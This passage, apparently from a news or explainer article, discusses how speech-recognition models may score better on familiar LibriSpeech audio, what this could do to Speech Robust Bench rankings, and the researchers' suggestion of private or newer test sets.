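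An effect of that size is small compared with most of the differences in Speech Robust Bench, but it could reorder models that are less than a point apart. The size of any distortion in the published rankings is unknown, because LibriSpeech may have fewer mistakes in its reference transcripts for models to exploit, and Lebryk and colleagues tested different versions of Canary and Parakeet than Shah and colleagues did.

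The cause is also uncertain. Most of the models with the highest rates were trained on less than a million hours of audio, while Qwen3-ASR, which has a low rate, was trained on 40 million. Some speakers appear in both the training and test sets, but the models did no better on them than on others, so this overlap doesn't explain the rates. Lebryk and colleagues recommend private test sets, or at least recordings made after the models were trained. Adding a robustness benchmark's noise and echo to new recordings, then comparing the results with those on LibriSpeech, would show how much of a model's score depends on the familiar audio.
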